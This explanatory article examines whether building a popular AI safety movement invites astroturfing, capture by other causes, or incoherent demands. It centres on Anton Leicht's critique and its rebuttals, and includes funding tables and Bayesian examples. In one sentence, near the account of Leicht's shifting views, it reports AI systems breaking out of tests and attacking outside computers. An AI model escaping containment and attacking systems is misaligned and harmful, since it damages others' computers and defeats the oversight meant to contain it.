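# Astroturfing, capture and incoherent demands: the risks of a mass AI safety movement and how campaigners try to avoid them

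## What astroturfing, capture and a movement's demands are

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. For most of its history, researchers, policy staff and a few donors did this work. Since about 2023, several groups have also tried to turn it into a popular movement, with protests, petitions, volunteer lobbying and, in 2025, hunger strikes. Critics, some of whom share the worry about AI, expect that such a movement will be fake or look fake (astroturfing), that someone else will take it over (capture), and that it will ask governments for things that do not fit together (incoherent demands).

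### From officials and laboratories to the public

The older approach, which campaigners call the inside game, put people who worried about AI into jobs at the leading laboratories, in government and at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists among its results President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act. Inside the laboratories, safety staff won computing power for their research, while sceptics feared that their presence mainly helped the companies look careful. Then in August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend without limit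 on elections but must name their donors. Insiders had no voters behind them and little with which to counter that money, and public unease about AI was the obvious place to look for support.

As late as June 2025, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that there was no public movement, only scattered disputes such as the Hollywood strikes of 2023. By the following spring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was describing a surge of populist anger at AI companies, on the left and the right, as a new opportunity for safety advocates. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had already acted on it. In January 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, it brought about 90 union, religious and political figures to New Orleans and deliberately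 left industry out, although major technology executives had attended its 2017 conference at Asilomar. The meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and a petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, now seeks a million signatures for it. Humans in Control (2026), a cross-party group that began the same January, wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election.

The Inquirer also reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, which found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. Campaigners worried about existential risk therefore hope to recruit people who mostly worry about other things.

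### Where the word astroturfing comes from

AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass that first covered the floor of the Astrodome, a stadium in Houston. People usually credit the word's political sense to Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas. Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* traces it to the Washington Post of 7 August 1985, where Bentsen dismissed a mountain of cards and letters about insurance as "generated mail" and said that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf.

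As part of tax reform, the Treasury had proposed to cut tax breaks for employee benefits. Life insurers responded with television adverts and a direct-mail campaign that, according to Time's *Peddling Influence*, delivered 7 million preprinted, postage-paid cards to Congress. The insurers estimated that by the time the bill passed the House, they had won back about $80 billion of the $100 billion in tax breaks at stake.

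*Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) repeats, without vouching for it, another version of the story in which Bentsen was talking about taxes on alcohol. This version seems to confuse the occasion with a later one, in April 1986, when he used the same joke about newspaper coupons from the distillers' lobby. He reported then that senders had altered a third of the 190 coupons his office received so that they supported the tax.

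Bentsen complained that somebody had generated the mail. Scholars have since put more weight on concealment, though they have not settled on a definition. Alloing and colleagues examined 41 articles on astroturfing, and the closest they found to agreement was an intention to make grassroots support look larger than it is. That is too broad to help much in judging a particular group, since nearly every campaign tries to look big. A more useful definition is that astroturfing means hiding who sponsors a message or group so that it seems to come from ordinary citizens. A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while an undisclosed sponsor directs it. A grassroots group is started, run and sustained mainly by its participants, even if others help them.

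In everyday politics, people use the word much more broadly. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* applies it both to a lobbyist who ghost-writes a letter for a local newspaper and to young Washington staffers who travel to Iowa to wave placards. Accusers often fail to distinguish between hidden sponsorship, open sponsorship, professional organising, and paid or scripted participation.

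### One letter campaign, run four ways

Suppose a foundation wants a state senator to vote for a bill that requires safety tests of powerful AI models, and the senator's office receives 2,000 letters supporting it.

The hidden sponsorship case is astroturfing. The foundation has set up a group called Parents for Tested AI, paid for its adverts and stamps, and kept its own name off everything. The parents who write are real and sincere, but the senator wrongly believes that 2,000 parents found one another unaided, and the parents may believe it too. Alloing and colleagues give the real example of Friends of Glass, which presents itself as a movement of European citizens who like glass bottles but is run by a public relations agency for the bottle manufacturers.

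Under open sponsorship, the foundation buys the same adverts and stamps, but every letter states who organised and paid for the campaign. The senator may discount the letters, perhaps heavily, but nobody has been misled. As a real example of openness about money, Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to the research nonprofit, including one of $22.7 million in October 2026.

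Professional organising is different again. Parents who are already angry about chatbots might hire a consultant, who works out which senators are undecided, trains volunteers and tells them which week to write. This is not deceptive as long as the parents do not conceal who pays the consultant. In *Grassroots for Hire*, Edward Walker studied the firms that sell such services, mostly to companies and trade groups, and he does not treat all their work as fake. He told the political scientist Henry Farrell that the picture of citizens rising up unprompted has always been something of a myth, because effective organising needs money, staff and some structure. A Los Angeles Times editorial (2007) likewise argued that this kind of lobbying should be legal but that nobody should disguise it as grassroots.

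The last version, paid or scripted participation, raises a question about the letter writers instead of the sponsor, and its problems can arise even when the sponsor's name is printed on every envelope. A parent who reads a form letter, agrees with it and signs it has been honest, although the senator learns less from it than from a letter the parent composed. Some signatories give the issue less thought. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Mailbag* reports that when one senator's office replied to a card in favour of protecting the domestic shoe industry, the sender answered that they were 12 and did not get to think about foreign policy. If the foundation secretly pays $20 for each signature, the letters are misleading evidence of what parents think. Forgery is worse. Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that when his office answered its mail, some constituents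 wrote back that they had known nothing of the message sent in their name and disagreed with it.

Walker also counts heavily paid participation and forgery as astroturfing. It is useful to distinguish these from hidden sponsorship because each is established by different evidence. Incorporation papers and bank records can expose a hidden sponsor, but to find out whether letters are sincere, someone has to ask the people who signed them. Evidence that a group takes foundation money or employs professionals does not by itself show that it deceives anyone.

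Incubation is the deliberate founding, funding or training of a movement by existing organisations. It can be open or hidden, so an incubated group is not necessarily astroturf.

### Capture, drift and incoherent demands

Astroturfing concerns who is really behind a movement when it presents itself to the public. A movement that starts out genuine can still be captured later, when someone else comes to steer it.

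Funder capture occurs when a group changes its goals or tactics to suit its funders. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that this happened to the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. In her account, the Garland Fund, its largest donor, drew it away from its campaign against lynching by tying money to education.

Francis calls that process movement capture, but her definition covers only private funders. For discussing AI, the term also has to cover a political party or a related cause taking over a movement's direction. If environmental groups joined an AI safety coalition, outvoted its founders and replaced its demand for model testing with a demand to ban data centres, that would be movement capture with no donor involved.

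Drift is the same change without anyone taking over. Humans First, an American group, is a plausible example. It launched in March 2026 as a cross-party campaign on AI safety, became a purely conservative organisation in April, and later turned towards protests against data centres. It is an imperfect example, because Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* suggests that attacks from other conservatives had a good deal to do with the April change. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, instead said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that left and right work too differently to share an organisation.

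A demand, or ask, is a specific action that a movement wants a government or company to take. Demands are incoherent when they conflict, keep changing, or do not follow from the reasons people joined. For example, a screenwriter who wants royalties whenever a company trains AI on scripts needs the training to continue, while a campaigner for a pause wants it to stop. A pause is a halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, in most proposals by international treaty. Similarly, moving a data centre to the next county would satisfy a resident who objects to its noise, but it would not help someone who fears superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

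However, a movement can still be coherent when its members have different motives. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, told Transformer that it welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. People disagree about whether a movement can maintain that agreement as it grows. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who opposes building a movement, expects capture and misguided proposals to occur together.

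### The groups and their money

PauseAI, a Dutch foundation, and PauseAI US, an American charity, are legally separate but share a central demand, a pause on frontier AI (the most capable models). Both are small. PauseAI had raised $715,000 in total by December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The founder of PauseAI US wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* that she began with gifts of about $400 to $10,000 and a grant from Lightspeed. In *PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore (2024) also listed several small early grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then gave the group nothing in its main round. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Pauseai Us* show another $100,000 from Manifold for Charity in 2024. Encode works on legislation rather than a pause, including SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI.

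Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most prominent philanthropic funder of AI safety. It grew out of effective altruism, a philosophy and community concerned with doing the most good. Its backer, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook and also invested in the AI company Anthropic. By early 2024, Coefficient Giving had given more than $10.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that later incubated Humans First and provided its first money as a loan. Transformer, which reported those figures, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder.

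Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found $125 million behind the industry group Leading the Future, about 175 times PauseAI's total. Its candidates favour what Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) calls a single, national approach to regulation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) identified Build American AI as its offshoot. Build American AI and Innovation Council Action are both 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which Americans call dark-money groups because they may spend on politics without naming their donors. AI safety advocates use this structure too. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Public First Action, a safety-minded 501(c)(4), had passed at least $5.5 million from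 unnamed donors to super PACs. A group can keep its donors private without posing as a crowd of citizens, so secrecy about donors is not the same as astroturfing.

A dash in the table leaves the question of funding open. It does not mean that the group hides its donors.

| Group | What it wants | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause on frontier AI development | Donations: $715,000 in all by December 2025, per Longterm Wiki |
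| PauseAI US | The same, through US lawmakers and protest | Individual donors, Lightspeed, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifold for Charity |
| Stop AI | No superintelligence | – |
| ControlAI | Human control of AI; signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | – |
| Encode | State AI safety laws, and no federal law overriding them | – |
| Future of Life Institute | Humans in charge of AI, and AI companies held accountable | – |
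| Humans First | Government approval of powerful models before release; opposes new data centres | Loan from the Center for AI Safety, unpaid in mid-2026; other funders unclear, per Transformer |
| Coefficient Giving | Funds AI safety research and policy work | Dustin Moskovitz |
| Leading the Future | One national set of AI rules, friendly to industry | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and others, per Scripps News |
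| Build American AI | Federal instead of state regulation | Donors undisclosed; offshoot of Leading the Future |
| Innovation Council Action | Support for the Trump administration's AI policy | Donors undisclosed |

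## The case against building an AI safety movement, and the replies

On 3 September 2025 Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Two weeks later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who helped found the field, were due to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. PauseAI had just made national headlines in Britain by attacking Google DeepMind, and MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, had begun to steer people into movement-building. Leicht wants policy that deals with the risks of frontier AI, but he thought this push, which he saw as well funded, would probably do more harm than good, and he urged funders to avoid it.

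His essay contains three arguments that can succeed or fail separately: that building a movement discredits public support that already exists, that the movement's demands will go out of date, and that more popular causes will take it over. (He also fears that protesters' excesses will rub off on experts, which is a question about the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's most confrontational members do to its moderates.)

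### Discrediting support that already exists

The argument about credibility has four premises.

1. Many voters already want AI regulated, and legislators respond to them.
2. Legislators respond because they take the calls and protests they notice as a sign of a much wider mood.
3. When legislators learn that organisations with an agenda built a movement, they stop reading its calls that way, and they begin to doubt calls that nobody organised.
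4. Sooner or later they will learn it.

By this argument, building a movement loses AI safety some of the support it would otherwise have had. This can happen even if the movement is not astroturf, because legislators may think an openly funded group's money could explain the calls they receive.

The obvious objection to the second premise is that a vote counts no matter who mobilized the voter. Leicht answers that politicians are betting that many others feel the same way as the 5,000 people in an anti-AI movement, rather than seeking "the juicy 5,000 votes" themselves. That bet looks much worse if somebody recruited and placed those people.

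His main evidence is the US Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to strike a proposed ban on state AI laws. He says popular opposition reached senators through Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn. In his view, it worked because senators believed the opposition was real and the ban's supporters had no good reply. He thinks those supporters could have traced the waves of calls back to AI safety groups if the groups had spent the previous months organising the populist right.

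The vote doesn't support everything Leicht concludes from it. Senators who liked the ban had little reason to vote for it once it was sure to fail, so the lopsided tally can't show how many of them the public had persuaded. Organised safety campaigners also took part. Leicht concedes in a footnote that PauseAI contributed, and says it did no damage only because Bannon's push was so much larger. The episode shows that public opposition can win with a little organised help, but it doesn't show how much help would have been too much.

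The American right had its own reasons to distrust AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes both evangelical scepticism, which starts from the belief that God created human beings, and anger over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whom a chatbot had encouraged to take his own life. His parents testified to Congress that September, too late to have influenced the vote. But Transformer heard about the evangelical scepticism from Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI. Genuine feeling often reaches reporters and legislators through professionals, which makes it hard to say where organic support ends.

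A later episode bears on the third and fourth premises. According to *AI 185 preference cascade*, by September 2026 people were already starting to admit that they thought AI might well kill everyone. Then the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and many more spoke up. Advocacy may have helped to start this process, but Coxon's resignation sped it up. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, records that opponents still called the warnings a bought-and-paid-for influence campaign. Leicht could fairly reply that years of funded advocacy had made the charge believable, and Johnston agrees that many well-funded groups are publicising AI risk. But if opponents will make the accusation whatever campaigners do, staying unorganised protects them less than Leicht's argument assumes.

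### What a flood of calls tells a senator

It helps to work the argument through as an inference by one legislator. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a state senator thinks there is a 0.3 chance that her district is broadly angry about AI. In an angry district, the chance that calls will flood her office before a vote is 0.6. In a calm district it is 0.05, since a few enthusiasts occasionally fill the lines. The calls come, and Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

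$$P(\text{anger}\mid\text{calls})=\frac{0.3\times 0.6}{0.3\times 0.6+0.7\times 0.05}=\frac{0.18}{0.215}\approx 0.84$$

An aide then tells her that a foundation has been paying for a campaign that could have filled the lines in a calm district too. The 0.05 becomes 0.5:

$$P(\text{anger}\mid\text{calls})=\frac{0.18}{0.18+0.7\times 0.5}=\frac{0.18}{0.53}\approx 0.34$$

Even if every caller was sincere, she is almost back where she started, because calls are now only 1.2 times as likely in an angry district as in a calm one, down from 12 times. This calculation leaves out the calls that the campaign would presumably add in an angry district as well. If those calls come independently of the spontaneous ones, the probability of calls from an angry district rises from 0.6 to about 0.79, and her estimate that the district is angry ends at about 0.40, still far below 0.84.

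Suspicion alone also does damage. Suppose no campaign exists, but the senator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that one does. She then puts the chance of a flood of calls from a calm district at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, and the calls raise her estimate only to 0.65. People who rang without any prompting lose influence because she suspects a campaign. If Leicht is right about how legislators think, this harm should worry campaigners most, because it falls on supporters who did nothing to cause it.

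An experiment could test whether real legislators think like this. A researcher could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of legislative staff that a foundation had organised some of the calls about a bill, then ask all of the staff how much weight they would give the other calls. Researchers have run similar experiments about hidden sponsors with ordinary readers, but a senator's staff deal with lobbying as part of their job and may discount it differently.

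### What restores the signal

The senator can look for evidence that the foundation could not have produced. Suppose a pollster with no ties to the campaign would find strong concern with probability 0.8 in an angry district and 0.2 in a calm one. If the poll finds strong concern, the probability she gives to her district being angry rises from 0.34 to about 0.67. A second poll with the same result raises it to about 0.89, provided the two polls' errors are independent. They would not be independent if both pollsters used the same leading question.

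National polls of this kind exist. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. According to Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming*, NBC News found in March 2026 that 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. A senator who has read these polls might start at 0.7 instead of 0.3. The suspect calls would then leave her at about 0.74, so the foundation's campaign would do little harm or good to her view of the public.

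Polls measure agreement better than they measure how much people care. Someone who tells Gallup that AI needs rules may never base a vote on it. Leicht said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August 2026 interview, that many legislators were still avoiding the issue and would wait for polling after the midterm elections to see whether voters had cared about it. If so, legislators do not rely on calls alone to judge how much voters care, and a tainted call campaign matters less than his 2025 essay implies.

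When people give something up to take part, that is evidence of how much they care. Suppose 200 constituents give up a day's pay to visit the senator's office. The chance of that might be 0.3 in an angry district and 0.02 in a calm one, even with the foundation at work. If the senator initially put the chance that her district is angry at 0.3, the visit would raise her estimate to about 0.87. Such visits are less likely than calls in either kind of district, but they better distinguish angry districts from calm ones. But if the foundation can cover the cost by replacing the lost wages and hiring the coaches, the 0.02 rises and the senator again learns little.

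Disclosure helps more modestly. If a group publishes how many calls it prompted, the recipient can set those aside and judge the rest.

### Whether legislators need a visible constituency

In the original example, with no foundation, the senator would also learn something if no one called: her belief would fall from 0.3 to about 0.15. PauseAI's main reply to sceptics starts from this inference. It describes an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because she thinks her voters would be writing to her about the issue if it really mattered. PauseAI says it encountered a real example in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

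The senator would be wrong to read much into silence if worried people do not know whom to write to. Suppose that even an angry district has just a 0.1 probability of flooding her office with calls when nobody organises it. If the phones stay quiet, she should then lower her estimate that the district is angry only from 0.3 to about 0.29. On this account, organising creates the signal that Leicht fears it will spoil, because it gives angry voters a way to be heard.

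PauseAI takes its idea of a convincing constituency from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress the powerful by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Participants show worthiness by looking like respectable people who deserve a hearing, for example by putting clergy at the front of a march. They show unity by making the same demand, often under the same banner. They show numbers through headcounts and signatures, and commitment through their willingness to accept hardship or risk, such as standing in the rain or facing arrest.

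PauseAI expects its ordinary supporters to provide unity, numbers and commitment, while experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person provide worthiness. It argues that clumsy letters do no harm, because representatives care more that a constituent took the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. But it also gives supporters a tool that sends a personalised email to a representative in under a minute, which raises numbers by removing most of the effort that was supposed to demonstrate commitment. By contrast, PauseAI's march in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people. Giving up a Saturday is decent evidence of commitment, but 300 is a small number for a city of that size.

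Both sides can be partly right under the senator's arithmetic. Organising makes calls more informative when it raises their likelihood by a larger factor in angry districts than in calm ones. Training volunteers where people are already worried should do this, while paying a call centre to ring from everywhere should not. PauseAI now has participation figures from its email tool, so somebody could compare the emails sent from each constituency with independent polling there. The emails are informative about voters if they rise and fall with the polling, but Leicht's complaint is justified if they follow PauseAI's spending instead.

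Evidence is mixed on whether legislators need pressure from organised voters before they act. ControlAI, a campaign group that mostly briefs politicians, reached more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation, according to Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*. It won this support without a mass movement, although it also advertises to the public. But signing a statement is much easier for a lawmaker than fighting for a law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, while the government's AI bill stalls. PauseAI would say the bill is stalled because voters aren't organised. The reason might equally be that the government wants investment, which no plausible number of emails would overcome. A good test would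 follow lawmakers who already accept the argument, and see whether they do more after a local group starts in their constituency than similar lawmakers without one.

Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, observes that the coalition against the ban on state laws held together because stopping legislation is easy to rally around, whereas passing something substantive invites disputes over detail. This is another reason to doubt that existing support is enough. The Senate vote shows that diffuse anger can block a bill, but it is weak evidence that the same anger can pass one. Even that victory proved fragile. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach*, describe how President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them.

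### Who may organise the public

John Sherman, who came to AI risk from outside the field and explains it on the YouTube channel The AI Risk Network, replied to Leicht angrily and on moral grounds. He wrote that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who knows and talks about the greatest risk to people's families. He also argued, on practical grounds, that no mass movement has ever succeeded without the masses and that people believe their neighbours more than they believe experts.

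Leicht answered that he had never told anyone to stay out. He wrote that democratic engagement with AI is important, but that he opposes strategically "building and incubating" it. He argued that a scandal over incubation might hurt Sherman's own work by making every campaigner look hired, and that nobody needs to build a movement if the public cares as much as Sherman thinks.

This answers the moral charge, at least as Leicht's position stood in 2025, but it answers the practical one less well. Edward Walker found in his work on professional campaigning that effective participation usually takes money and staff. A parent who starts a local group has to book a room, and may soon ask a foundation to pay the rent. Leicht's distinction does not make clear when her engagement becomes incubation. It would be easier to apply if it depended on who started the group and who can overrule its members,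 instead of on whether someone coordinated it.

By April 2026 his position was harder to reconcile with that answer. *Seductive Salience* (Leicht, 2026) argues that once voters care intensely about AI, policy comes to depend on the general mood about prices and jobs, so policies that need precision should stay out of public attention for as long as possible. Leicht suggests that advocates on both sides could use political spending to keep politicians from raising such issues. He admits that this delays the public's say and that the thought keeps him up at night. He defends it by arguing that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term and let voters judge the record, so he is only "buying some time".

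That defence has some force for treaty negotiations, where early publicity can wreck a compromise. It is weaker when judged by his 2025 complaint that organised money would distort what legislators learn about the public, because money spent to keep an issue quiet distorts it too. A legislator who heard nothing about AI would have to wonder whether her voters were content or someone had paid to keep the issue quiet.

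### Demands that go out of date

Leicht's second argument is that a movement can't easily change its demands. Members commit to specific demands and judge their success by them, so a change can feel like betrayal and set off infighting. Useful AI policy, he says, has to keep changing because nobody yet knows much about what works and the technology keeps moving. The right policy depends, for example, on how competitive Chinese models are and whether developers make gains by training ever larger models or by using more computing power when a model runs. In his view, a movement that had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation, would be defending something unworkable.

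Progress is also hard to measure. Road safety campaigners could shift their focus from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still tell if they were succeeding, because everyone could check whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may even be setbacks, for example if a company stops releasing its best models to the public but keeps using them internally. Without an agreed measure, leaders who want to change course have little evidence to offer their members.

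Leicht uses Brexit as a comparison. The Leave campaign won by uniting people who disliked the European Union for very different reasons behind a single policy. They did not stay united on anything else, and UKIP, the party that had pressed for the referendum, did badly in the following years. Leicht concludes that a mixed crowd can rally behind one large, fixed demand, but that AI safety doesn't have one, since proposals such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection are sensible but don't rouse people.

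A commenter under the essay used the same example to argue the opposite. Within a decade, much the same coalition had reassembled under the same leader, still campaigning on migration and control but now also complaining that elites had thwarted Brexit. The commenter argued that shifting goals are often a strength of populist movements, and that a populist campaign for a pause could keep enlarging its demands and blame AI elites for every disappointment. This history seems better than Leicht's, which stops at UKIP's slump, and it weakens the premise that movements cannot change their demands. It still gives people who want careful policy little reason to build a movement, as the commenter recognised, because goals that expand to keep a crowd angry are unlikely to follow the evidence about AI.

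PauseAI disputes a different premise, arguing that AI safety does have a demand large and simple enough to rally around, which is a pause under an international treaty. This is at least as ambitious as leaving the European Union, and it will not date as quickly as a numerical threshold. PauseAI also says that the pause is only an instrument, and that it would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. Yet it says that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged set of policies. These positions would conflict if a better policy did appear, because PauseAI would then have to lead thousands of supporters away from the demand it is named after. Leicht says movements cannot do this.

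Leicht thinks a movement would make the problem worse by supporting "AI safety" in general and leaving the details to experts. A legislator who wants credit with worried voters can pass any bill with AI in its title, and if the movement has not tied its support to particular provisions, she has no reason to choose a useful bill over an easy one.

Leicht's critics say his own programme has a similar gap. In *Press Play To Continue* he proposes transparency rules first, then independent audits of AI companies, and then narrow laws to fix whatever the audits reveal. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a point-by-point reply from spring 2026, asks what happens if the audits show that only a global pause would be safe enough, and says that advocates of gradual steps never answer this. The question is fair, because anyone who defers their hardest demand has to explain where the political support for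 it will eventually come from.

Two claims in this argument can be tested. Experts could review the AI safety proposals of 2023 and say which they would still want as law, which would show how quickly demands go out of date. The history of other movements can show how often a change of demand led to a split. The claim that people cannot see extinction risk fall is harder to dispute. A campaign could track something visible instead, such as whether a treaty exists or how many countries have signed it, but these measures are a poorer guide to safety than a death rate.

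### Takeover by more popular causes

Few of the people who want AI regulated came to that view by reading about loss of control. Leicht concludes that anyone who builds a movement will have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. Those causes have simpler demands and more political appeal than AI safety. Strict message discipline might stop them from taking over the movement, but he has already argued that safety lacks a message stable enough to enforce, so this argument depends on his earlier one about stale demands. He expects the movement to become "an everything bagel of populist commitments", with extinction as one concern among many.

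In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht used the bill to argue that when such a coalition settles the details, nearly every other interest involved will have a bigger lobby than catastrophic risk. Safety advocates might get a pause without the ban on chip exports, or limits on deploying models without limits on developing them in private. He thinks a partial pause is worse than none, because a halt in the United States alone would push chips, money and researchers to countries where voters have less control. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* likewise called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition and noted that the bill neither defined "safe" nor offered a route to a treaty.

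The bill's text supports the safety advocates' case more than this suggests. As a commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* pointed out, it would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to any country without laws to protect humanity from existential risk, as well as laws to protect workers and the environment. Leicht knew about the export controls and thought them inadequate, since supply chains can move. Neither side can prove much from a bill with almost no chance of passing, because Leicht's prediction is about what negotiators drop when they are a few votes short, and this bill never got that far.

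It is also unclear whether anyone took over a movement. Sanders had campaigned against oligarchs for decades before he shifted his attacks to "AI oligarchs", as Hayward (2026) puts it in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*. Leicht himself suspects that this wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway. If so, an existing movement adopted AI as an issue and some safety advocates joined it. Those advocates may end up with little influence, but they did not lose a movement they had built. Humans First comes closer to what Leicht predicted, because it moved from AI safety towards protests against data centres.

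Some campaigners welcome what he would call capture. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that AI regulation is fundamentally the same kind of fight against corporate power that labour and the populist left have always fought. Its author managed the general election campaign of Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and now advises a group called Guardrails Alliance. According to the post, any law that seriously reduces existential risk will also reduce the AI companies' profits, so the companies will resist it just as they resist laws on jobs or on chatbots in schools. A shared opponent gives these causes a reason to cooperate, but not a shared demand. A company could satisfy the unions by compensating every worker it displaces and still carry on towards superintelligence.

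A related fear is that when one party adopts an issue, the other will turn against it. garrison (2026) replies in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that this does not happen to issues that are already popular. When Sanders opposed Flock surveillance cameras, for instance, many right-wing users agreed with him while saying how much they disliked him. President Trump also retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism, because the tariffs were unpopular. These examples are well chosen but are not a representative sample, and someone who believed the opposite could pick others.

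Some experimental evidence counts against a premise of the takeover argument, that fear about jobs will readily drive a movement. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, researchers in several countries showed people competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives shifted policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to take political action and lowered support for the most extreme petitions. Reading a narrative in a survey differs greatly from losing a job or living beside a data centre. But if the result holds outside the survey, the neighbouring causes may be less able to mobilise people than Leicht supposes, and so less able to take a movement over.

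One could test his argument directly by following a few campaign groups for some years and recording what share of their public demands concerns catastrophic risk. A steady fall in that share as membership grows would support his argument, particularly if the newer members had joined over jobs or electricity bills.

### How Leicht's view changed

The 2025 essay assumes that AI safety funders could choose not to build a popular movement. Leicht's alternative at the time, described that October in *The Devil You Know*, was a deal between insiders: safety advocates and the technology companies' allies in the Trump administration. Leicht preferred this to a long fight that would leave populists in charge of AI policy.

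By the following spring a movement was forming anyway. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argued that safety advocates should join and steer it. It found Leicht's fear oddly specific, since he seemed to imagine advocates with just enough power to mess things up but too little to get what they wanted. Leicht replied in the comments that he now expected the movement to happen either way, but objected to attaching existential risk to it. He thought safety advocates could easily have enough influence to help popularise a pause and damage their own standing, but not enough to secure the difficult international part. His critic countered that a pause is an obvious idea that would spread without their help, and that the national security establishment would never let the United States pause alone. Leicht doubted that officials would be strong enough to delay a popular pause for the sake of negotiations,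 yet unable or unwilling to kill it.

His reasons had shifted along with his expectations. *Press Play To Continue* and *Seductive Salience* both argue that a crowd can push AI policy in a general direction but not with precision, and he believes that in this field a policy that narrowly misses its aim can be worse than no policy. Neither relies on the claim that organising makes public support look fake. He had also begun to blame industry more. *Failing the Future* (Leicht, 2026) warned that if AI companies kept blocking moderate laws, a populist backlash would leave them without allies by 2028.

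Leicht also became more worried about the danger over the summer. In March he had written that the AI revolution was going better than anyone had a right to hope. In August, after AI systems had broken out of tests and attacked outside computers, he wrote in *Locked Down* that "big risks are getting closer" and that governments would take control of the most powerful systems. According to ChinaTalk's summary of its interview with him that month, pausing AI would not work but a coordinated slowdown might. The idea already had support inside the industry. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development, and Choussat and Khoja (2026) report in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the same message.

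## Experiments on what hidden sponsorship does to trust

Leicht's argument about credibility depends on a guess that people who learn an organisation was behind a campaign will discount that campaign, and then others that look similar. Researchers have tested parts of this guess since the 2000s, though on students and members of the public rather than legislators, and mostly with companies as the hidden organisation.

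When a journalist exposes a front group, readers learn that the group deceived them, that a wealthy backer is paying for it, and that the journalist thinks they should object. Any of these could lower trust by itself. AI safety groups mostly take money from philanthropists and disclose at least some of it, so they are more likely to face awkward questions about funding, or accusations that may be untrue, than proof of deception. An experiment that presents all three pieces of information together can't show how much such questions or accusations alone would damage trust.

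### Exposed front groups

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, followed 204 students from three universities in the American Midwest over four weeks. The researchers used real groups whose names suggested the opposite of what they lobbied for. One was the National Wetlands Coalition, which had ExxonMobil among its sponsors and opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. The others were Citizens for Better Medicare, sponsored by Merck, and Keep America Beautiful, sponsored by Pepsi-Cola.

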